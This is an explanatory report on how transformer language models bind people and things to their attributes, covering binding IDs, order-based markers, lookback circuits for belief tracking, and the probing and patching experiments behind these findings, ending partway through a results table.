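# How Language Models Keep Track of Individuals, and When They Mix Them Up

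## What does it take to keep track of an individual?

Entity tracking is the task of identifying the people and things in a text and keeping track of which information belongs to each. For example, the task could be to read "Alice lives in the capital of France. Bob lives in the capital of Thailand." and answer the question "Which city does Bob live in?"

The answer is Bangkok, but reaching it takes several steps. A reader has to notice that there are two people, connect Alice with France and Bob with Thailand, and recognise the Bob in the question as the Bob in the second sentence. The reader then has to pick out Bob's country rather than Alice's and know that its capital is Bangkok, which the text never mentions. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) tested language models, the kind of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude,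 on almost exactly this text. A language model has no separate place to record that Bob goes with Thailand, so any link between them has to be somewhere in the many numbers it computes with.

In this report, an entity is an individual person or thing that a text is about. A mention is a stretch of text that refers to an entity, such as a name or a pronoun. An attribute is anything the text states about an entity, such as a home city, a trait, or a belief.

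### Three ways to lose track

Linguists worked on this long before language models existed. In *Discourse Referents* (1969), Karttunen imagined a device that keeps track of the individuals in a conversation and what the speakers have said about them. Such a device must at least recognise when a sentence introduces somebody or something new. "I have a car" does, so the speaker can go on with "It is black". "I don't have a car" also contains "a car" but introduces nothing, so "It is black" makes no sense after it. "Mary wants to marry a Swede" introduces somebody only if there is a particular Swede she wants to marry. Karttunen used the term "discourse referent" for something that a text introduces and later mentions can refer back to. The semanticist Irene Heim later pictured referents as file cards, where the reader takes out a new card for "a car" and adds to the old card for "the car" (discussed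 in Fraurud 1990).

Binding is the model's internal link between an entity and its attributes, equivalent to having the right entry on the right card. In a misbinding, two people have separate cards but an entry is on the wrong one, so the model answers that Bob lives in Paris when the other person does. In a merge, two people share one card. For example, a text mentions Dr Patel the dentist and Dr Patel the surgeon, and the model writes about a single Dr Patel who does both jobs. In a split, one person has two cards. For example, a text introduces Ms Okafor as a nurse and later calls her Ada, and the model cannot say what Ada does for a living.

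Misbindings and merges are easy to confuse because both can produce the same false sentence, such as "Bob lives in Paris." A misbinding still leaves two people, so a correction may only have to move the attribute from one to the other, whereas a merge leaves no second person to move it to. Asking how many people the text mentions, and whether Alice and Bob are the same person, can help distinguish the two faults. The answers are not conclusive, since a model might keep two people separate internally and still write a sentence that treats them as one. "Merge" can mean either that the model represents two entities as one or that it only describes them as one, so any claim of a merge should specify which.

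### The binding problem

People make binding errors too, and psychologists have induced them in experiments. Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* that vision first registers features such as colour and shape separately, across the whole scene at once, and that focused attention then acts as the "glue" that joins them into objects. Their search experiments fit this theory well. When people looked for a green T among green Xs and brown Ts, each extra item on the card added about 60 milliseconds to the search, as if they were checking the items one by one. When a single feature was enough to identify the target (anything blue, or any S), each extra item added about 3 milliseconds.

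More striking is what happens when attention is short. Treisman, in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, describes flashing up coloured letters between two digits and asking people to report the digits first. On about a third of trials they then reported a colour and a letter in the wrong combination, nearly as often as they got a combination right. The colour had been there and so had the letter. Only the link was wrong, which makes these "illusory conjunctions" about as pure a case of misbinding as one could ask for. (Attention in a transformer, described below, shares its name with Treisman's attention but is a different mechanism.)

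For neural networks, the issue was theoretical before it was experimental. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) traces it to the debates of the 1980s over whether networks could serve as models of thought. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected in 1988 that a network which only switches on its units for John, loving and Mary represents "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" in the same way. Storing the Alice and Bob text by adding vectors (lists of numbers) has the same problem. Let *a* and *b* stand for Alice and Bob, and *p* and *k* for Paris and Bangkok. The sum *a* + *p* + *b* + *k* is the same whether Alice lives in Paris and Bob in Bangkok or the other way round.

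Paul Smolensky's reply, in 1990, was to multiply before adding. Take the product of each person's vector with the vector for that person's city (the tensor product, a table holding every number of one vector times every number of the other), and add the two tables together:

*M* = *p* ⊗ *a* + *k* ⊗ *b*

Multiplying the table by Bob's vector looks up where Bob lives. The result is *p*(*a*·*b*) + *k*(*b*·*b*), where the dot stands for the overlap between two vectors. If Alice's and Bob's vectors have length one and are at right angles, then *a*·*b* is 0 and *b*·*b* is 1, so the result is *k*, the vector for Bangkok. If the vectors overlap by 0.3, the result is Bangkok plus 0.3 of Paris. If they are identical, the result is *p* + *k* for either person, which is a merge. In this scheme, how badly two people get mixed up depends on how similar their vectors are. Whether trained language models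 do anything like this is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how they are built.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers, 64 of them in Qwen3-32B, the open model at the centre of Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*. The vector at a given token and layer is an activation. Each layer adds something to it and leaves the rest in place, so there is a running total at every token, the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, one layer does this to the stream *h*:

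*h*′ = *h* + Attn(*h*)

*h*_next = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

The second step, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one token at a time. It transforms the contents of that token's stream and writes the result back.

Attention matters most for keeping track of people because it is the step that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. A head computes a vector called a query from the current token, and a key and a value from every token it can look at. It compares the query with each key, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, blends the values in those proportions and adds the blend to the current token's stream. Roughly, the query specifies what to look for, the keys describe what each token contains, and the values are the information the head copies. When the model is about to answer the question about Bob, some head needs a query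 that matches the key at "Thailand" better than the key at "France". This is difficult because only its position in the text connects the word "Thailand" to Bob.

Attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' example, "Tim loves tea", a head at "tea" can fetch information about Tim, but the activations at "Tim" never contain information about tea. Likewise, in the Alice and Bob text, the stream at "Alice" holds nothing about France, so any record that the two go together has to sit at "France" or later. Depth also limits what a head can fetch. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a head at layer 3 can draw only on what earlier tokens' streams hold at that layer. If the model works something out at an early token in layer 40, later tokens cannot fetch it in layer 20.

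One vector can hold many pieces of information at once because different directions in it can stand for different things, just as a point on a map gives both a latitude and a longitude. The strong form of this idea is that every concept is best represented by a direction. Barez and colleagues call this unproven and list counterexamples. A good deal of evidence supports the weaker form, that many concepts are best represented this way, and most methods for studying individuals inside a model depend on it.

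### Two stores of information

The model gets Bob's country and Thailand's capital from different places. The fact that Bob lives in Thailand comes only from this text, so, as Feng and Steinhardt note, the model has to hold it in activations, which it computes afresh for each text. The model learned during training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, and it keeps that fact in its weights, the numbers that training sets and that normally stay fixed afterwards. The studies that Barez and colleagues review place much of this factual memory in the MLPs, which seem to work like a lookup table, where a pattern in the stream retrieves the associated facts. Barez and colleagues also warn against tying facts too neatly to particular parts of a model, since it can store the same information in several places.

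The two stores fail separately. A model that answers "Paris" has the right geography but the wrong person, while one that answers "Chiang Mai" has correctly connected Bob with Thailand but has stored incorrect information about Thailand.

Information about a person, too, can be in one store or both. Information about the Alice of the example is only in the activations, and is lost once the text is gone. Information about Marie Curie is in the weights before the model is given a prompt, and a text about her adds information to the activations that may contradict what the model learned in training. Real people can also share a name. Michael Jordan the basketball player and Michael Jordan the machine-learning researcher both appear in the kind of text that models train on, and if a model has merged them in its weights, even a clear prompt might not be enough to separate them.

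### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers studying these questions rely mostly on four tools. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from activations, such as which country Bob lives in. It multiplies the activation by a set of learned weights, adds a constant and outputs a guess. Since a probe can succeed by exploiting accidental patterns, careful researchers train a second one on random labels and report how much better the real one does. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) showed that one can also build probes from Smolensky's products, without training them in the usual way.

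Patching, also called an interchange intervention, tests what an activation causes. Researchers run the model on a text in which Bob lives in the capital of Italy and save the activations at "Italy". They then run it on the original text, replacing the activations at "Thailand" with the saved ones. If the answer changes from Bangkok to Rome, the activations at that token were supplying Bob's country.

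Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs, to push its behaviour in some direction. A common way to get the vector is to take the average activations over texts that show some behaviour and subtract the average over texts that don't. Barez and colleagues caution that a vector which works on one kind of text may fail on another.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few for each activation. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. Unlike with a probe, they don't have to decide beforehand what to look for.

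### Readable information and used information

A successful probe shows that information can be read from the activations, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues mention leftovers from earlier processing that stay in the residual stream even though no later layer uses them.

Bogdan and Lindsey found that information can be readable from a token's activations without the model using it to answer a particular question. They studied lists of characters such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." Using probes, they could read a character's trait from the tokens about that character and also, with high accuracy, from the tokens about the next one. They then asked Qwen3-32B whether the list included anyone tall, and patched its activations. Patching Alice's tokens changed the answer, while patching Bob's tokens, where Alice's height was also readable, had almost no effect. But patching Bob's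 tokens did affect the answer when the question was who came after Alice, so the model was using information about Alice there to answer that question.

The gap also appears in probes for truth. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe that sorts true from false in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into sparse autoencoder features. It ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's behaviour. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Switching off features that ranked high on both flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for features that only the probe used and 1% for random features.

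A probe can also fail to recover information that the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in image models that count objects, patching certain middle-layer activations flipped the prediction, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. If deleting information changes nothing, the model may still use that information, because it may have a second copy.

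A model may write about the two Drs Patel as one person without having completely merged them internally. If a probe can distinguish the dentist from the surgeon in the model's activations, that is evidence against a complete merge, but it doesn't show whether the distinction influenced what the model wrote. Testing that requires patching the dentist's activations into the surgeon's place and checking whether the text changes.

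## How does a model mark which attribute belongs to whom?

In the example of Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, the model's activations have to connect each country with the right person. One way would be to copy Alice's name into the activation at "France". Feng and Steinhardt found that the models they studied usually do something less direct. The model puts the same abstract marker, called a binding ID, on "Alice" and "France", and a different one on "Bob" and "Thailand". The mechanism has four steps:

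1. For each pair in the text, the model forms a marker that does not depend on who or what is in the pair. Call these markers 0 and 1.
2. The activation at "Alice" holds Alice and marker 0, and the activation at "Bob" holds Bob and marker 1.
3. The activation at "France" holds France and marker 0, and the activation at "Thailand" holds Thailand and marker 1.
4. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute that has the same marker as Bob. That is Thailand, so the answer is Bangkok.

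The model can put a marker in the activation at "Alice" and then put the same marker in the activation at "France". The activation at "Alice" can't contain anything about France itself, because "France" comes later in the text.

### Two predictions

Feng and Steinhardt tested two consequences of this account on LLaMA-30B, a model from 2023, using 100 texts that each mentioned two people and two countries.

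Factorizability means that each activation contains only its own person or country plus a marker. Suppose another text puts Carol in Italy, and we paste the activations at "Italy" over those at "France". If the model links people and countries by copying names, the pasted activations contain Carol's name, and nothing connects them to Alice. If they contain only Italy and marker 0, the same marker as Alice's, the model should now place Alice in Rome. Feng and Steinhardt found that the model's answers did change this way. When they also pasted in the other text's person, the model answered correctly for the new person and spread its guesses about evenly when asked about the old one. They held the activations at later tokens fixed, so the patch could not change the answer by altering those.

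The other prediction, position independence, is that the model should match markers wherever they are in the text. LLaMA models compute position inside each attention step and don't store it in the residual stream, so researchers can change an activation's apparent position without changing its contents. Feng and Steinhardt moved the activations for the two people past each other until they had traded positions. If the link depended on position, the model would now answer that Alice lives in Bangkok, but its answers hardly changed. Moving the activations for the two countries had a small effect, which favoured whichever country came later, no matter whose it was. This looks more like a general preference for recent text than a record of who lives where.

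### Swapping the markers

How does the model attach a marker? Feng and Steinhardt proposed that it simply adds one vector to another. Write Γ_E(*e*, *k*) for the activation at a person *e* with marker *k*, and Γ_A(*a*, *k*) for the activation at an attribute *a* with marker *k*. Then

Γ_E(*e*, *k*) = f_E(*e*) + b_E(*k*)

Γ_A(*a*, *k*) = f_A(*a*) + b_A(*k*)

Here f_E(Bob) is a vector for Bob, and b_E(1) is the vector for marker 1 on people. The vector for the same marker on attributes is b_A(1), which may differ from b_E(1) as long as the model can match the two.

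The earlier sum *a* + *p* + *b* + *k* could not distinguish the two versions of the story because it combined everything into one vector. Here each sum stays at its own token. If the model added all four activations together, the two versions would again give the same total, even with the markers.

The markers never appear on their own, only added to some person or country, but one can estimate the difference between two of them. For any country *a*,

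Δ_A(1) = Γ_A(*a*, 1) − Γ_A(*a*, 0) = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

since f_A(*a*) cancels. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this from 500 samples, taking the average activation at the second country minus the average at the first, so that the particular countries average out. They got Δ_E(1) from the people in the same way.

Now add Δ_A(1) at "France" and subtract it at "Thailand":

f_A(France) + b_A(0) + Δ_A(1) = f_A(France) + b_A(1)

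f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1) − Δ_A(1) = f_A(Thailand) + b_A(0)

France now has Bob's marker and Thailand has Alice's, so the model should say that Bob lives in Paris. Swapping the people's markers instead should have the same effect, and swapping both pairs should restore the right answers. The accuracies below are for questions about the first and the second person. An answer counts as correct if it fits the original text.

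| Markers exchanged | Using the estimated difference | Using a random vector of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 / 1.00 | |
| Countries | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| People | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 1.00 |

This is a misbinding produced on purpose. Both people and both countries are still present, and a second swap undoes the error. The swap also affects further reasoning. Feng and Steinhardt told LLaMA-65B where two people live and which colour the resident of each city likes, then asked for one person's favourite colour. Accuracy for the two people was 0.73 and 0.79 without a swap, about 0.26 after one swap, and 0.71 and 0.77 after both.

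### How far apart markers have to be

Feng and Steinhardt also tested LLaMA-13B by giving both pairs the same marker, which reduced the model to guessing. They then added back mixtures of the markers estimated from texts about three people. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two new markers were close together, but the model could distinguish the pairs again when the markers were far apart, even with mixtures that used negative weights. Markers therefore seem to form a continuous subspace, in which nearby ones are hard to distinguish.

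In Smolensky's scheme, people get mixed up when their own vectors are similar. With binding IDs, a model can mix up Alice and Bob when their IDs are too close, even if their own vectors are completely different.

The markers are not specific to countries. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the markers in three-person texts about capitals with markers from other tasks. Markers from the capitals task gave an accuracy of 0.88. Those from sentences of the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" gave 0.87, those from a task about favourite foods 0.80, and those from a task about coloured shapes 0.71. Random vectors gave 0.31, which is about the accuracy of guessing. Markers from short biographies gave only 0.47, perhaps because each attribute there was a whole sentence and the method changes only a token or so. The swaps also worked better in larger models.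 Every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested used binding IDs, while the smallest did not show them clearly.

### Direct binding

Feng and Steinhardt found a different mechanism in a multiple-choice task. The text listed the answer options first ("C: Negative", then "A: Positive"), followed by a film review to classify. They took a second text with the letters exchanged and copied its activations into the first, but only those at "ative", the end of the word "Negative", and at the space after it. If the model used binding IDs, this should have done nothing, because both texts have the same word in the same place in the list. Instead, it almost completely switched which letter the model gave, so those activations must have contained the letter itself. They call this direct binding.

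LLaMA-30B couldn't do this task at all, so the result comes from Tulu-13B, a model with extra training on following instructions. The difference might therefore come from that training as well as from the format of the question.

### Is a binding ID more than an order number?

Alice and France are both first in their lists, and Bob and Thailand are both second, so the markers might just be the numbers one and two. Position independence doesn't rule this out. Feng and Steinhardt moved the activations after the model had computed them, so a number the model assigned on first reading would have moved with them.

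In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave Llama2-7B texts about seven objects in seven boxes, starting with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M, a map in Box H and a coat in Box L. They then asked about a box and looked at the activations at its name in the question. In the middle layers, one direction tracked the order of the boxes, from first to last. When they pushed the activation for Box Z along this direction, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone after one step and the map after two. After three steps it gave the map again instead of the coat, and after four it gave the string, the object after the coat, as expected. Dai and colleagues explain such errors by saying that each place in the order covers a stretch of the direction, so a step of fixed size can fall short or go too far.

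The direction does not measure distance in tokens. Adding filler such as "I will find out that" at the start moved every box later in the text, but the activations' positions along the direction had almost no correlation with the filler's length.

More surprisingly, the numbering hardly depended on whether the objects were in the boxes. Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that the apple, the bell and the boxes were just lying in various places. The order of the objects still matched the order of the boxes nearly as well as before. So a shared number is not, on its own, evidence that the model represents the object as being inside the box.

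The models tested in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) counted facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. Zhou measured the activation at the end of questions about people in Carol's position. It was closer to the average for a second fact than for a third in 99.2% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, and in 96.2% in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

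Zhou also took the average difference in activations between questions about a first and a second fact and added it to the activations for a question about a new list. If the list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", this should change the answer to a question about Petra from buckwheat to amaranth. Across all such shifts in order of mention in lists of four facts, Qwen gave the intended answer 84.1% of the time, Gemma 53.9% and Llama 36.2%. Adding random directions almost never produced the intended answer.

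A single number can't distinguish a person's attributes when a text gives several of the same kind, as in "Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin." *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) found that Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B arrange such attributes in something like a grid, with one direction for the person's number and another for the relation's (born in, living in). Shifting an activation along the relation direction lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the answer in the next cell. The relation number follows the order in which relations first appeared, and this numbering persisted when later people's attributes were shuffled. Relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", also lay closer together, so the number isn't purely a count.

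These two accounts differ when a person is mentioned more than once. If the model numbers facts, a Bob who appears in the second sentence and again in the ninth gets two numbers, and something else has to connect them, or the model could treat him as two people. If it numbers people, everything about Bob can stay in one row of the grid. The example texts of Dai and colleagues deal with one person at a time, so they can't easily show which happens in a longer story.

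Markers don't have to come from order of mention. According to *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025), models that take images as input use an object's position in the picture as a marker to connect its features. In Feng and Steinhardt's experiments, mixtures with negative weights also worked as markers, even though they don't correspond to any position in a list. Most likely, the model normally uses order to choose the markers but can match any markers that are different enough from each other.

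The original evidence comes from older models. Feng and Steinhardt's date from 2023, and the 2024 study covered Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia. The 2026 work also found the order code in Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, and Zhou found it in models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes reliance on order, independent of content, as a common finding of this research. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found order information in the queries and keys that attention heads compare, along with separate information about the words themselves. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that order becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list, so models also use such other cues for retrieval.

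### How binding arises in training

A transformer has to learn binding IDs in training, because no one builds them in. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". The actual data used arbitrary tokens in pairs that kept changing, so the networks could not memorise who was tall. To test for binding IDs, Li and Webb swapped the average markers at the final token and counted how often the network gave the other person's attribute.

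With varied data it did so every time, even for names not used to estimate the markers. The rate fell to 23% with a vocabulary of only five tokens, and to 44% when each token appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute. A plain network with no attention also reached 100%, which suggests that varied data matters more than anything special about transformers. How far this applies to ordinary text is unclear. "Alice" is nearly always the entity there and hardly ever the attribute, which resembles the 44% condition, yet large language models do develop markers.

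A network can also get good results for a while without proper binding. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer of 37.8 million parameters on 17-line programs. Lines such as "k=2", "j=k" and "w=j" set up chains, and the last line asked for the value of one variable, here *w*. Other chains were distractors. For the first 800 training steps, the network learned only that the answer is a number, and got about 12% right. It then jumped to 56% by giving the number on the first or second line, which often worked because long chains tended to start there. It learned to follow the chains only from about step 34,000, and ended above 99.9%.

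To see how the finished network did this, Wu and colleagues replaced activations with those from a program with a different starting number, and checked where this changed the answer. In most programs, attention heads in successive layers passed the number along the chain from line to line. But when the answer was on the first line, the network still mostly sent that number straight to the end, a shortcut it had learned early on and kept after learning the general method. A network can therefore score perfectly on a test while still using a rule of thumb that happens to give the right answer.

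Something similar happens in a full-sized language model. Zhou examined ten training checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. After 5 billion tokens of training, the activations at the end of a question reflected which person the question named, regardless of the order of the facts. By 42 billion tokens, they reflected order of mention instead, but the model could not yet answer reliably and got only about half the questions right.

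A large gap can remain between having the information and giving the right answer. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave Pythia models lists of six names with a task for each, followed by distracting text and a question about one name. In the usable models with at least 1 billion parameters, probes' accuracy at reading the correct task rose during training to 65 to 71%. In the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, accuracy stayed near chance for six tasks.

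At the end of training, Pythia-1.4B got 272 of 400 questions wrong, but a probe picked the right task on 225 of those. Early in training, the probe was right on only 75 of 330 errors. In a related test, steering the final model towards the probe's choice corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random push of the same strength corrected 21. So in many of these errors, the model had not completely lost the binding. But the steering doesn't show where the model's own processing went wrong, because it may work by a route the model doesn't normally use.

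The number of pairs a model can handle varies widely. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, increased the number of pairs until recall fell below halfway between chance and the model's score on a single pair. Among 29 open models, this took between 3 pairs and 24, the most the test allowed. Size alone didn't explain the differences. Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters all failed at between 3 and 6 pairs, whereas Qwen2.5 reached 10 pairs with 1.5 billion parameters, the test's limit with 3 billion, and only 16 with 7 billion. The median was 16 pairs for models with newer training recipes and 3 for those with older ones.

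More pairs also take much longer to learn. In small transformers trained directly on the task, the number of steps before binding appeared grew roughly as the number of pairs to the power 2.58 in one implementation and 2.12 in another, so doubling the pairs took about four to six times as many steps. These figures include only the runs in which the network learned the task.

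## How does a model look up the right individual later?

To use the markers from the previous section, the model must find the right one when a question comes, perhaps many sentences later. Attention heads have to do this, because only they move information between tokens. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) worked out which heads do it in Llama-7B and what information they pass to each other.

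Each text listed seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on) and ended with "Box F contains the", where the next word should be "apple". The list names each object before its box, but the last phrase names the box first, so the model can't find the same phrase earlier and copy the word after it. Llama-7B got 66% right, compared with the 14% expected from guessing among the seven objects.

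### A circuit of 72 heads

Prakash and colleagues searched backwards from the answer. They replaced the signal from each head with the one it produces on an unrelated list, and kept the heads whose replacement did most damage to the right answer. They then looked for the heads that feed those heads, and so on. After dropping heads that contributed little, they had 72 in four groups. Information passes through them in this order:

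1. At the "F" in the list, five Structure Reader heads collect information from that part of the list, "the apple is in Box F".
2. At the "F" in the final phrase, twenty Position Detector heads fetch this information and pass on where in the list the right object is.
3. At the last token, seven Position Transmitter heads copy the position over from the second "F".
4. Also at the last token, forty Value Fetcher heads use the position to attend to "apple" and copy the word into the last token's stream.

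When the researchers replaced the output of every head except these 72 with its average, the model still got 66% of answers right. When they kept random sets of 72 heads instead, it got almost none right.

Surprisingly, the middle groups pass on a position in the list, rather than the word "apple" or the letter F. Prakash and colleagues tested this with pairs of lists, each followed by a question. The first list might put the document in Box X, the pot in Box Y and the cross in Box Z, with a question about Box X. The question after the second list is about its own third box, which contains a computer. They then took heads' outputs from the model's run on the second list and patched them into its run on the first. Patching a head that carries the object should make the model answer "computer", while patching one that carries a position should make it answer "cross", the third object in the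 first list. By this kind of test, 14 of the 20 Position Detectors and 5 of the 7 Position Transmitters carried position, and all 40 Value Fetchers carried the object.

Prakash and colleagues speculate that the model tracks position by counting statements that link an object to a box, which would fit the order numbers in the previous section. Adding an object and box at the start of the list changed what the Position Transmitters carried, as did changing "is in" to "is not in". Irrelevant text there made little difference, so the model doesn't seem to be counting words.

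Extra training on arithmetic raised accuracy on the box task to 82%, and the model still relied mainly on the same 72 heads. When the researchers copied the Value Fetchers' outputs from an arithmetic-trained model into the original, the original matched the trained model's accuracy. Those outputs already reflect any improvement in the earlier heads, so this result doesn't show that the whole gain comes from the last step. Copying the Position Transmitters' outputs also raised accuracy considerably.

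The group names are only a rough guide to what the heads do. Prakash and colleagues could not establish what the Structure Readers do, so named them after the tokens these heads attend to. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) later had two systems built on Claude Opus 4.1 analyse the circuit again. Both found that several Value Fetchers do not consistently behave as originally described.

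### Pointers and addresses

In the last two steps of the circuit, the model gets a position and then uses it to fetch a word. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly in larger models and named it a lookback (*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, 2025).

In a lookback, the model makes two copies of the same piece of information. It stores one copy, the address, at an earlier token with the payload, which is information the model may need later. It puts the other copy, the pointer, at the token where it needs the payload. The pointer forms an attention head's query, and the address forms the key. When they match, the head copies the payload to the pointer's token.

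The study used short stories about two characters. In a typical one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question might be what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model finds the answer like this:

1. It numbers the characters, the containers and the drinks by order of appearance. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second.
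2. The activation at "coffee" receives the numbers for Carla and the cup, which form an address. The payload is the drink's own number.
3. When the question names Carla and the cup, their numbers go to the last token as a pointer. The pointer matches the address at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
4. "Second drink" now works as a pointer itself. It matches the number at "coffee" and retrieves the word. This is the answer lookback.

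This bookkeeping is useful even for a two-sentence story, because the model processes the story before it receives the question. As Prakash and colleagues point out, addresses let the model leave information where it is until a question requires it.

The best evidence for the two stages comes from patching the last token. In the first text, Bob and his beer come first and the right answer is "coffee". In the second text, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers copied the last token's activation from the second text into the first, one layer at a time. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, copying it after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so by then the activation contained the word. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both texts. That makes sense if the activation contained "first drink" at that stage, and the model then looked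 up the first drink in the first text.

Another experiment tested whether the pointer and the address are copies of the same thing. If they are, exchanging the order numbers at the characters and containers should change both copies, which would still match, so the answer should stay the same. The answer did stay the same, but when the researchers also held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that the address kept its old numbers, the model gave the other drink. This worked in layers 20 to 34.

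Each test used 80 stories on which the model answered correctly without interference, so the results show more about how the model succeeds than about how it fails. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

### What each character believes

The two lookbacks described so far could also answer questions that aren't about beliefs. Carla believes that the cup contains coffee because she put it there, so a question about what she poured would have the same answer.

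Beliefs matter more when the story adds "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Now Bob should know about the coffee, even though the address at "coffee" contains only the numbers for Carla and the cup. Carla should still not know about the beer, and the instructions tell the model to answer "unknown" in such cases.

Prakash and colleagues found evidence of a third lookback here, in which the model forms a marker at the sentence about who can see whom, and later tokens carry a pointer to it. The researchers took a story in which Bob can't see Carla and patched in activations from one in which he can. Patching the sentence about seeing in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, as did patching the question and answer tokens after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, only patching both changed the answer, probably because a single patch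 leaves a pointer from one story and a marker from the other, which don't match.

This lookback may retrieve Carla's order number, which the model could then use to look up what she did and attribute that knowledge to Bob. The researchers could not determine whether it does, because each story had only two characters.

With three characters, all three models could answer when nobody saw anybody else, but none could do so consistently once the story stated who saw whom. Smaller models often failed even with two characters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 72% right without the sentences about seeing and 31% with them, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct got 95% and 92%. Prakash and colleagues also tried BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories about beliefs. The experiments they could run on it gave similar results at similar layers, but the information was in different directions in the activations,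 so a probe that finds a character's order number in one kind of story might miss it in another.

In the two-character stories, a character either knows what is in a container or does not. A false belief is harder because the model has to keep two conflicting values for the same thing. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied texts in which Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red. In models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 families, they found a small set of directions that controls which colour the model gives. Patching this set changed answers about reality almost as much as answers about Anna's belief, so it contains a colour but not whose view the colour belongs to. A separate set of directions, at the question, controls whether the model gives the believed colour or the real one. Patching this second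 set switched the model between the two colours in the text it was reading, without bringing in a colour from the text the patch came from.

If this is right, a model can store both colours correctly and still attribute the wrong one to Anna, because the mistake happens only when it answers the question. Steele and colleagues used a small set of sentence templates, so how far this extends to ordinary stories is unknown.

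They also compared beliefs the text states with beliefs the model has to infer from what a character saw. Changing whom the character saw changed the inferred belief in 99% of cases and hardly affected the stated one. The model represented both kinds of belief in largely the same directions, which suggests that it can skip the lookback about seeing when the text states what someone believes.

*Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for interpretability research, reports that Pythia models have separate attention heads for the facts and for another person's belief. Sometimes the person's belief distorted the model's answer about the facts, and sometimes the facts overrode the person's belief. Adjusting these heads produced net gains of 15.3% in the model with 410 million parameters, 8.8% in the one with 1 billion and 3.5% in the one with 2.8 billion. Hints in the prompt produced gains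 of at most 3.1%.

### One patch, three different answers

Both studies by Prakash and colleagues describe retrieval by position. But the stories in the lookback study have only two or three characters, and the evidence from the study with seven boxes is weaker. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether position is still enough for retrieval in a list of 20.

Suppose the text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. The model could find the answer in three ways. A positional mechanism works out that Tim is in the fourth group and retrieves the fourth food. A lexical mechanism retrieves the food that goes with the name "Tim". A reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to "tea" that the model picked up at an earlier step.

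Normally all three lead to tea, so the answer can't show which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore wrote a second text so that the three would lead to different answers: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann. They copied the activation at the last token of the second text into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The model then finished answering with the first text still in its context.

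| Information that decides the answer | What it picks out in the first text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position: second group | Joe's food | jam |
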